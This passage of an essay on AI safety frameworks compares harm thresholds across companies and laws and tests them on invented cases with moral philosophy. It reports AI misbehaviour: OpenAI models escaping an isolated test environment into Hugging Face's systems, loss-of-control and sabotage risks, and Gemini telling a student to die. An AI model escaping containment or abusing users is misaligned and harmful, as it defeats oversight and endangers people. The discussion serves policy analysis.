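| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
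| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | "Catastrophic risks", which the first edition (2023) illustrated with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model; automated research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | "Severe" harm, judged by what a model can do | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
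| California, SB 53 | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | Expert-level help with weapons of the same four kinds; cyberattacks, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of developer or user |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Close to California's list |
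| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number; large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

The military standard that Khlaaf adapted classes one death or a loss of $10 million as catastrophic. The two American states set the threshold at 51 people or $1 billion. OpenAI's framework sets it at thousands of people or at least $100 billion.

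The difference in numbers matters less than what happens to hazards below the threshold. A contractor who follows the military standard assesses the lesser hazards too, so a hazard's class affects how urgently it must be dealt with. Under a frontier framework, hazards below the threshold are not assessed at all. Feakins and colleagues had this in mind when they complained that severity is judged in AI safety cases before anyone has listed the hazards.

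The casualty figures also matter less than they appear to. A model that ran a chemical plant badly and killed 60 people would exceed California's figure, but the deaths might well fall outside the definition because incompetence is not on the state's list of conduct. OpenAI mentions 50 fatalities in its legal framework, while California's statute also counts serious injuries. An explosion that maimed 60 workers without killing any could therefore meet California's figure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI gives its figure only as an example of severe harm.

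### OpenAI's five criteria and the five cases

OpenAI doesn't track every ability that might lead to severe harm. Under the Preparedness Framework a risk must meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can describe a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale of thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars.
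4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it after a certain point.

Crude jokes are easy to measure, since a tester can ask for a hundred of them and count the results, but they fail nearly every other criterion for inclusion in the framework. There is no credible path from one joke in a private chat to thousands of deaths, and the harm is not new, since people already told ethnic jokes before 2021.

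The teenager's case is less simple. A chatbot's encouragement could plausibly lead to a death, and OpenAI already has relevant tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives results on self-harm and emotional reliance for users under 18. One death is far below the bar for severity, but the Preparedness Framework, unlike California's law, doesn't require all the victims to come from one incident. A service with 300 million users would reach 3,000 victims if it gravely harmed one user in 100,000. It is arguable whether this harm would be new, because companion apps existed before 2021 but were much less fluent. The case probably fails the last criterion, because the deaths would come one at a time and the company could retrain the model after the first few, if it noticed them.

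The sums are similar for the robot. An unguarded gripper that crushes two hands a year in one warehouse would crush 4,000 a year in 2,000 warehouses, which counts as thousands of grave injuries. Each victim feels the harm at once, and engineers can measure how often a gripper closes on a hand. The robot falls outside the framework because this kind of harm is not new. Presses and conveyor belts maimed people long before language models existed. A worker might find this an odd reason to exclude such injuries, but it makes sense if the framework is meant to catch what existing inspectors would miss.

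The hiring model fails several criteria. An auditor can easily measure its bias, but employers discriminated before 2021, with and without software. A court can order compensation and a firm can reconsider the applications, so the damage is at least partly reversible. Its severity depends on whether an assessor adds up lost wages across an economy, and on whether they subtract the wages of the people hired instead.

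The epidemic is the only case that easily qualifies. OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release, including fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. But if the attackers could have found the missing knowledge in a textbook, the model's help was not new. An outbreak that killed 200 people would also fall below OpenAI's threshold, although it would be four times California's.

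The requirement that a risk be measurable can conflict with this view's aim of covering the worst outcomes, such as a nuclear explosion. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories in 2025, largely because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The company did not think the danger was small, and it continued to train its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons and kept nuclear risk on a list for further research.

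### Persuasion leaves and comes back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. OpenAI was concerned that a model could change people's beliefs effectively enough to, for example, swing an election. In April 2025 it removed the category, saying that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and monitor users for violations.

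OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one, but three were likely obstacles. Propaganda is old, so a new tool for it is not clearly "net new". Influence usually works slowly enough for opponents to respond. Severity is defined in deaths and dollars, so a stolen election that killed nobody and did not disrupt markets would not count. People who value democracy for its own sake will see that as a flaw in the definition.

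European law takes the wider view. The AI Act counts effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole" among systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting what large populations, or people with important decisions to make, believe and do. A developer that has signed the Code cannot drop the category for failing the company's own test.

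The *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly brings back harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, but only in part. OpenAI describes three tiers of danger, with examples, for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of harm in the other three areas but is still in the early stages of developing a method for manipulation. It also thinks monitoring after release will often do more good than testing a model beforehand.

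That last opinion has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, paid advertising and an audience, none of which appears in a laboratory test. Google DeepMind faced the same problem, but in September 2025 it introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, while saying that it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity" (Google DeepMind, 2025). So two companies that reserve their frameworks for severe harm disagree about whether a developer can usefully test for manipulation before release.

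### A threshold in use

OpenAI's framework had its first real test at the Critical level in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research computers more strictly, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, reporting that Astra, given suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

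This is good evidence for the catastrophe view. Astra had not hurt anyone, so a framework triggered only by injuries would not have applied, yet the rating delayed a major product. It is less clear how strictly OpenAI followed its framework. Under the 2025 version, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads in August but let others continue under new controls.

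Such ratings measure what a model can do, which evidently isn't enough to predict what it will do on a badly sealed network. In July of the same summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The company's monitoring at the time did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. The break-in came nowhere near causing thousands of deaths, but OpenAI treated it as a warning of more serious incidents.

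In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which, Axios said, dated from 2023. OpenAI described an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said that a framework to codify this was in preparation.

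The next instalment, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, came out on 18 November and sorts safeguards by stage: research, use by staff, and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it looks for accounts involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself, and distillation (training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities). These changes extend protection to earlier stages of a model's life but do little to widen the range of harms covered. Distillation is an odd item to list with biological weapons because its most obvious victim is OpenAI's business, although a copy might also lack the original's safeguards.

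### Two criticisms

Khlaaf returned to the subject with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that early risk analyses for nuclear systems gave societies explicit limits on tolerable risk, which engineers still apply to dangerous civilian and military equipment. Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have set their own, citing a race against rivals and speculative talk of extinction as justification. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and fear it will let armed forces adopt language models that would fail the tests for other military equipment. They want democratic institutions to decide how much loss of life is acceptable.

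OpenAI's Preparedness Framework supports part of the complaint. It sets a threshold of thousands of deaths for the disasters it covers and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, use a benchmark of one accident with core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

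The document also allows OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model after a rival had done so, which is fair but leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is a problem because OpenAI makes that finding itself. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

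A defender of the frameworks can answer that reactor engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, but nobody has data on AI-assisted epidemics. A made-up probability would only look rigorous. OpenAI takes a cruder, cautious approach and treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. That seems a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about what a model can do, but it doesn't answer who should decide what risk is tolerable.

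*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic to Anthropic's February 2026 revision but shows the same tension. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also fears that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

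The other criticism is that the framework obliges OpenAI to examine too few risks. Sam Coggins, Alexander Saeri and colleagues made it in a 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used the study of affordances, the actions that an object or a rule makes easy or hard, to classify what OpenAI's text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They then compared the risks it covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts known AI risks into 24 groups, from discrimination and false information to loss of control. The framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of these risks. They also found that it encourages the release of models whose dangerous abilities fall short of High, and that it leaves OpenAI's chief executive free to release more dangerous ones.

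Holders of the catastrophe view can accept the count, because they want the framework to cover only mass harm. The catalogue gives each group of risks the same weight, so a framework that prevented every pandemic and nothing else would score just as badly. OpenAI can add that it examines many of the missing harms elsewhere. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports results on violence, self-harm, hateful images and the treatment of teenagers in a chapter separate from the Preparedness ratings.

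That reply is weaker because the two kinds of test have different consequences. A Critical rating triggers published requirements that apply even before release. For the tests concerning teenagers, the system card reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories, and warns that the scores do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Improvement on the last model is welcome, but it is not the same as meeting a stated minimum score that OpenAI requires for release.

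The finding about the chief executive is harder to dismiss, since the framework lets the Safety Advisory Group make recommendations but leaves decisions to OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a committee of the board. California's SB 53 has changed the position somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement. The Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra, remains the company's own policy, and it can change that policy when it likes.

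## The broad view: every harm from AI counts

Critics complained that OpenAI's framework covers only a small minority of known AI risks. That is a fault only if a safety framework ought to cover the others. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the idea behind the complaint, that safety concerns every harm AI causes, whatever its size. They define AI safety as a field of research that includes every project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development or deployment of AI systems, and no others. A study of racial bias in hiring software therefore belongs to the same field as a study of whether a future AI would let people switch it off.

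The word "development" makes this definition wider than it may look. It covers the energy that companies use to train a model and any harm to the workers who prepare the data, neither of which would show up in a test of the model's answers.

### Two purposes for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many researchers to agree with their definition, but think the field often works with a narrower one. Their method, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, is to ask which concept people should adopt, whatever concept they use now. A good definition of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help reduce the harm AI does.

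Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two others. The catastrophic definition limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The engineering definition counts only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some engineers are less strict and only want AI developers to apply lessons from safety engineering.

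Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that both rival definitions fail to explain what unites AI safety research. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to trick a model with altered inputs, train it on people's preferences, or work out what happens inside it. These methods apply to small harms as well as large ones, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that hate speech and bomb instructions have a common cause. The catastrophic definition would exclude much of this work, or admit it only when the researchers argue that it will help against future disasters. Two teams could then run the same experiment, but only one would count as doing AI safety research because it mentioned future systems.

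The engineering definition excludes some philosophical work, such as the long debate over whether an intelligent machine would have reason to seek power whatever its goals were. An engineer's methods are of little use for that question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject any definition wider than their own, because it would have to include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and they can't see what all the included projects would have in common.

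Harding and Kirk-Giannini test the definitions against the second purpose by imagining three research communities. In the first, all projects compete on how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult anyone who knows how to prevent it. The other two follow the same rule, but one considers only future catastrophes and the other considers only engineering. They conclude that the unrestricted community would prevent the most harm, because the others automatically pass over some useful projects and some knowledgeable people. They also fear that a company could advertise its work on distant catastrophes while resisting rules about present harms.

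This comparison is close to true by definition. Removing a restriction can never make the best available choice worse, so a community that always picks the most useful projects will do at least as well without the restriction. But real funders do not always pick the most useful projects. Suppose a committee has ten grants to give. It can estimate the benefit of a bias audit fairly well, but its estimate for a project on engineered epidemics could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Nobody could then tell in advance whether reserving five grants for work on catastrophes would do better or worse than relying on the committee's own judgement.

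Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it merits as a way of reducing harm. They suspect that it merits no more priority than other work, but they offer no estimate. Their rule works only if somebody can compare a wrongful rejection with a small chance of an epidemic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate very different AI risks on one scale of severity, but warned that the same rating might not mean the same severity for different kinds of harm.

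### From a field of research to a list of duties

Most of the practical advice in *What Is AI Safety?* concerns researchers. People who study social harms and people who study catastrophes should publish in the same places and read each other's work. AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe. These changes could all be made without giving developers new duties.

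Adding a harm to a safety framework creates duties, so it demands more than accepting a conference paper on that harm. A paper on ethnic jokes uses up a place in the programme, but a law that puts ethnic jokes into a safety framework makes every developer test for them, record the results and perhaps delay a release. Researchers can usefully study a harm for years before anyone knows how to measure it, but a duty needs a test that a developer can fail, and the broad definition doesn't supply one.

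A broad definition of harm suits the list of hazards that engineers make before they judge severity. A framework could require developers to look for every kind of harm but reserve its more demanding duties for severe ones. However, the definition does not help in deciding which harms are severe.

The broad definition also leaves "harm" undefined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on earlier lists, which include hateful content and demeaning portrayals of social groups. In a footnote, they say that safety research takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that somebody with enough information could measure whether it has occurred. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field. The definition therefore can't be used to decide whether a crude joke harms anybody.

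The broad view covers every harm from AI, but not everything that could be wrong with an AI system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude several moral questions from safety because those questions are not mainly about reducing harm. One is legitimacy, meaning whether anyone has the right to use a system to exercise power over others. Another is justice for people a system has already harmed. They also exclude openness valued for its own sake and the design of systems that would improve people's lives.

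For the hiring model, preventing discrimination is a safety matter. Whether an employer may let software make hiring decisions at all is a question of legitimacy, and compensation for the rejected applicants is a question of justice. These matters overlap, since an employer who expects to pay compensation has a motive to fix the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that one project can belong to several fields.

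### Who decides, and who used the word first

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, made a more political case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach. They wanted "sociotechnical" safety, which examines a system together with the people and institutions around it. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they argued that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy", and that making AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values. This goes further than Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who leave justice to another field.

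Their title also raises a practical point. People who build models are likely to define safety by the problems they know how to solve. An account of a workshop Lazar co-organised, published by Stanford Ethics in Society, describes community advocacy groups as a notable omission from much AI safety work and says they may have significant knowledge to offer. In the warehouse, the people who load the boxes know when they reach past the gripper, and an engineer who never asks them may miss the hazard.

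Nelson also disputes the history. She told Albergotti that the basic work on safety "always included a broad definition", first among academic researchers and then in technology companies' trust and safety teams. In her account, the British government narrowed the subject in 2023, when it announced an AI Safety Institute to study technical problems with future advanced AI. American policy kept the broad sense, which included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and worker surveillance.

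Albergotti, by contrast, writes that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was the phrase of a small group concerned with largely theoretical catastrophes, while people who studied bias saw their work as belonging to separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the same broad meaning as Nelson, but they too say that the phrase has had its catastrophic sense from the start. Nelson may well be right that people worked on harmful algorithms early on, but they seem to have called that work something else. Legislators drafting a framework can choose a meaning without finding out who used it first.

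Published research is firmer evidence of what the field covers than anyone's memory. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

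Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, or corrupted and unusual inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. Other groups deal with poor monitoring, badly specified goals and deliberate attacks. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes the few papers that discuss extinction directly. They conclude that most AI safety research continues the ordinary work of making technology reliable. They think equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives away researchers, misleads the public and gives people who doubt predictions of extinction a reason to resist safety measures in general.

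This result is partly due to the search terms, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the indexes also leave out most preprints and the online forums where many people who worry about extinction publish. Their review still refutes the claim that AI safety has only ever meant preventing extinction. It gives much less support to the idea that every harm belongs in the field, since none of the eight groups is specifically for offensive text or discrimination.

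### Unfair systems that pass as safe

Some critics who care about social harms distrust the word "safety" even in its broad sense. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then vice president, called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as well as threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) objected that even this speech tied policy to the goal of "safe AI".

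*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) explains what could go wrong, using almost the same case as the hiring model. Software rejects a woman's job application for reasons connected with her sex or race. The software has not malfunctioned and no one has hacked it, so quality and security checks would find nothing. She has to show that the rejection was unfair, but if the software gives no reasons, she has no evidence, and the company can go on describing the system as safe.

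Deepak P. therefore wants openness about the software's code and training data, the goals its owners gave it, and the reasons for each decision. He mainly criticises the narrow sense of safety that governments and companies promoted in late 2023, but he finds broad declarations little better. Twenty-nine governments met in New Delhi that December and endorsed AI "rooted in democratic values and human rights", but he saw hardly any effort in the safety initiatives of the time to put such aims into practice. He fears that the safety label will give harmful systems a "veneer of safety".

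He was writing within months of these announcements, so he could judge their wording but little of their effect. His objection is more about enforcement than scope. A broad framework would answer most of it by requiring employers to explain each rejection and letting outsiders compare the results for different groups. Merely adding "discrimination" to the framework's list of risks would not help a rejected applicant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could support these requirements, because their definition of safety work includes openness that helps people discover and prevent harm.

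### Broad lists in use

Several well-known documents already list many kinds of harm together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a guide to the risks of generative AI (models that produce text, images and similar content), published as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, scores chatbots by how often their answers break its rules. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and an international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The largest list is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which OpenAI's critics used. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes it.

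| Document | What it lists | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Twelve risks: weapons information; confident falsehoods; dangerous, violent or hateful content; loss of privacy; environmental damage; bias and uniformity; unhealthy reliance on AI; unreliable public information; cyberattacks; breaches of intellectual property; obscene or abusive imagery; untraceable parts from suppliers | Voluntary guidance for organisations |
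| AILuminate | Twelve hazards: violent crime; sex-related crime; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; weapons of mass harm; non-violent crime; defamation; hate; breaches of privacy; breaches of intellectual property; sexual content; unqualified specialist advice | Comparing chatbots |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Deciding what the makers of high-risk systems will have to report |
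| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, such as unreliable answers and loss of control; wider social effects, such as changes in the labour market | Informing governments |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; relations between people and computers; social, economic and environmental harm; system safety, failures and limitations | A reference database |

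Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) have so far collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists in a database, *The AI risk repository*. They built it because different lists use different words for the same concern, so the total is not a count of separate dangers. The total grows whenever they add a list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine new lists added about 200 categories in December 2025.

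Some of the categories are very wide. The Repository's group for toxic content runs from child sexual abuse material to swearing, and NIST's heading for intellectual property could cover the song lyrics that OpenAI forbids its models to reproduce. NIST's "obscene" category is narrower than its name suggests. It concerns imagery that can cause harm, so merely crude writing would hardly qualify. Its main examples are synthetic images of child abuse and sexual images of adults who did not consent. NIST reports that the victims of such images can suffer declining mental health and even suicidal thoughts, and this harm is why it lists obscene content alongside weapons information.

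These lists also show that a framework can cover a harm without calling it a safety problem. NIST labels each risk with the qualities of a trustworthy system that it threatens, one of which is "safe". It gives that label to weapons information and hateful content, but files bias under fairness and reliability. Similarly, only one of the Repository's seven domains has "safety" in its name. An organisation that works through either list will consider the hiring model, however it defines "safety".

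Even long lists of harms have gaps. NIST limited its guide to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems, so the guide covers copyright but not an AI that escapes human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include both. The guide also has no obvious heading for physical injuries caused by machines, and AILuminate tests only what chatbots write. People who start from a chatbot's answers evidently think of offensive text sooner than physical injury.

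The EU's definition avoids this gap because it is based on what happens to people. It covers several kinds of damage and requires most of them to be serious, but any breach of the duties that protect fundamental rights can count.

### Verdicts on the five cases

The table applies the definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, NIST's list and the EU's definition of a serious incident to the invented cases.

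| Case | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | NIST | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joke | Inside, if hateful content counts as harm | Hateful and stereotyping content | Very unlikely |
| The teenager | Inside | Encouragement of self-harm; emotional entanglement with a chatbot | Yes, if the teenager's health suffers seriously |
| The robot | Inside | No obvious heading | Yes |
| The hiring model | Discrimination inside; compensation outside | Harmful bias | Yes, if it breaches EU equality law |
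| The epidemic | Inside | Weapons information | Yes |

A broad framework must cover the joke if it harms anyone. NIST points out that harm presumes a comparison with how things would have been otherwise, and the man who asked for the joke and laughed at it seems no worse off, since he could have found a similar one online. But a popular assistant may tell such jokes in millions of conversations. The lists that Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on also count a demeaning portrayal of a group as a harm even when nobody can name an injured person, so anyone who accepts those lists has to include the joke.

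Ranking by merit would then put it near the bottom. That is a reason to spend very little on it, perhaps one automated test before each release, but the broad view gives no reason to remove it from the list.

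## Where offence ends and injury begins

The crude joke belongs on the broad view's list only if it harms somebody, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave that question open. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about when unpleasant words start to injure people. They had human speakers and criminal law in mind, but most of their tests also work for a chatbot.

### Mill's principle and Feinberg's addition

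John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Neither the adult's own good nor other people's disapproval is a sufficient reason. Speech can still cause such harm. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish a man who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because the mob makes an attack likely.

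Mill said much less about offence. He allowed society to forbid indecent acts in public even if the same acts in private were nobody else's business, and he barely explained why. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg supplied a theory more than a century later. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, the things in which that person has a stake, such as health, income and reputation. This definition is wider than the ISO/IEC one and covers the applicants whom the hiring model wrongly rejects. He defined offence as a disliked state of mind. His list of such states, quoted in study questions from MIT OpenCourseWare, includes disgust, irritation, embarrassment, shame and boredom.

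Feinberg (1985), in *Offense to others*, argues that preventing offence is always a relevant reason for a law, though a weaker one than preventing harm. He asks the reader to imagine a bus passenger who cannot get off without missing an appointment and has to sit through 31 disgusting, embarrassing or insulting scenes. The scenes injure nobody, yet most readers will find at least one they would want the law to stop.

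Almost anything offends someone, so Feinberg wanted legislators to weigh the offence against the value of the conduct. Offence is more serious if it is intense, lasts a long time and would affect most people. It counts for less if people can easily avoid it or if only someone unusually sensitive would feel it, and for nothing if they consented to it. The value of the conduct depends on its importance to the person who engages in it and its value to society. Free expression carries great weight, and spite counts against the offender.

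### A joke, a threat and a classmate

The table applies these tests to three things a chatbot might write.

| Test | A crude joke that the user requested | Sudden abuse of the user | Abuse of a classmate, which the user then posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity, duration and extent | Slight and brief | Possibly intense; most people would feel it | Possibly intense, and it lasts as long as the post |
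| Ease of avoiding it | Complete, since the user need not ask | None | Poor, since other pupils will pass it on |
| Consent | Yes | No | None from the classmate |
| Unusual sensitivity | Hardly relevant | Not needed for fear, but could make the result much worse | The same |
| Value of the conduct | Some amusement | None | None, and the spite counts against it |

An offensive joke that the user requested easily passes Feinberg's test. Other people may be disgusted to learn that strangers exchange such jokes with a chatbot in private. Feinberg let legislators weigh any suffering that this bare knowledge causes, which is usually slight. People who want a ban even though nobody suffers are relying on a principle he rejected, legal moralism, which holds that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral.

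In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about ageing adults when it suddenly called him "a burden on society" and told him, "Please die." He told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day. Google described the answer as nonsensical, acknowledged that it broke company policy and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. By Feinberg's tests this was a serious offence, since Reddy had done nothing to invite it and it had no value for anyone. He seems to have suffered no lasting injury. His sister was with him, and he pointed out that someone alone and already thinking of self-harm might have reacted very differently.

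Feinberg's discount for unusual sensitivity makes sense for offence, because otherwise the most easily shocked person would set the rules for everyone, but it is a problem for injury. English and American courts take the opposite approach there. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a person who wrongfully strikes someone with a thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised. The thesis *Offensive Conduct* criticises the law's "standard person" for similar reasons and argues that legislators should routinely consider groups with natural or socially constructed vulnerabilities. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is certain to talk to many people who are depressed or very young, so its developer cannot reasonably ignore unusual sensitivity when assessing an instruction to die, as it can when assessing swearing.

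When a user asks a model to write abuse about a classmate, the harm depends on what he does with the text. She may never learn of it if he deletes it, but he could make her ill by posting it every day for a month. The developer usually sees only the request and the answer, so it has to estimate how often such text reaches its target, as it would for any other hazard.

Feinberg was writing about criminal punishment. A company punishes nobody when its model declines to tell a joke, so it needs much less justification for its own rule against crude jokes than a legislature needs for a ban. But a law that requires every developer to test for crude jokes does coerce developers, so legislators would have to justify it by Feinberg's criteria.

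Regulating offence may also make the problem worse. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts Feinberg's premise that being offended can impair a person's liberty, much as a nuisance does, but argues that rules against offence can make people quicker to take it and so increase the total. This psychological prediction is hard to test. If he is right, a chatbot that answers every coarse remark with a short lecture could teach millions of people to find more remarks offensive. Protections against physical injury, such as guards on saws, don't make people easier to injure.

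### Waldron on hate speech and standing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks racist abuse mainly damages its targets' social standing, though their feelings matter too. *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) opens with a Muslim man in New Jersey whose two young children ask him what a sign means. It says not to serve Muslims or speak to them. Waldron argues that in a decent society everyone can walk into a shop or a school confident of being treated as an ordinary member of the public. The sign undermines that confidence and shows other bigots that they are not alone. Waldron does not want the law to protect people from offence, and he thinks a person can lose standing without feeling hurt.

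His argument applies mainly to words that are public and lasting. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 fit it well, because anyone on X could see a prominent company's product abusing Jews. The private joke hardly fits, because no member of the group sees it and nothing remains on display. A popular assistant known for readily insulting one group but refusing to insult others would be closer to the sign.

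Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, opposed laws against hate speech. He argued that a majority may fairly force a bigot to obey laws against discrimination only if the bigot had a chance to speak against them, so a state that silences him weakens its right to enforce them. Waldron answers that hate speech laws can leave people free to express the same opinions in less vicious language. Dworkin's argument has little force against a company's rules for its own chatbot, since a bigot who can't get ChatGPT to write a leaflet can still write it himself.

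A factual objection matters more for a safety framework. Waldron describes how hate speech could lower a group's standing, but somebody would have to measure whether it does, and how much a chatbot adds to what people already read. His argument gives good reason to treat public abuse of a group as more than offence, but it doesn't show how severe or how common the harm is.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

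The teenager in the five cases has real counterparts. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. A legal analysis from George Mason University (2026) concludes from the case that a court may treat Character.AI as a product subject to product liability law.

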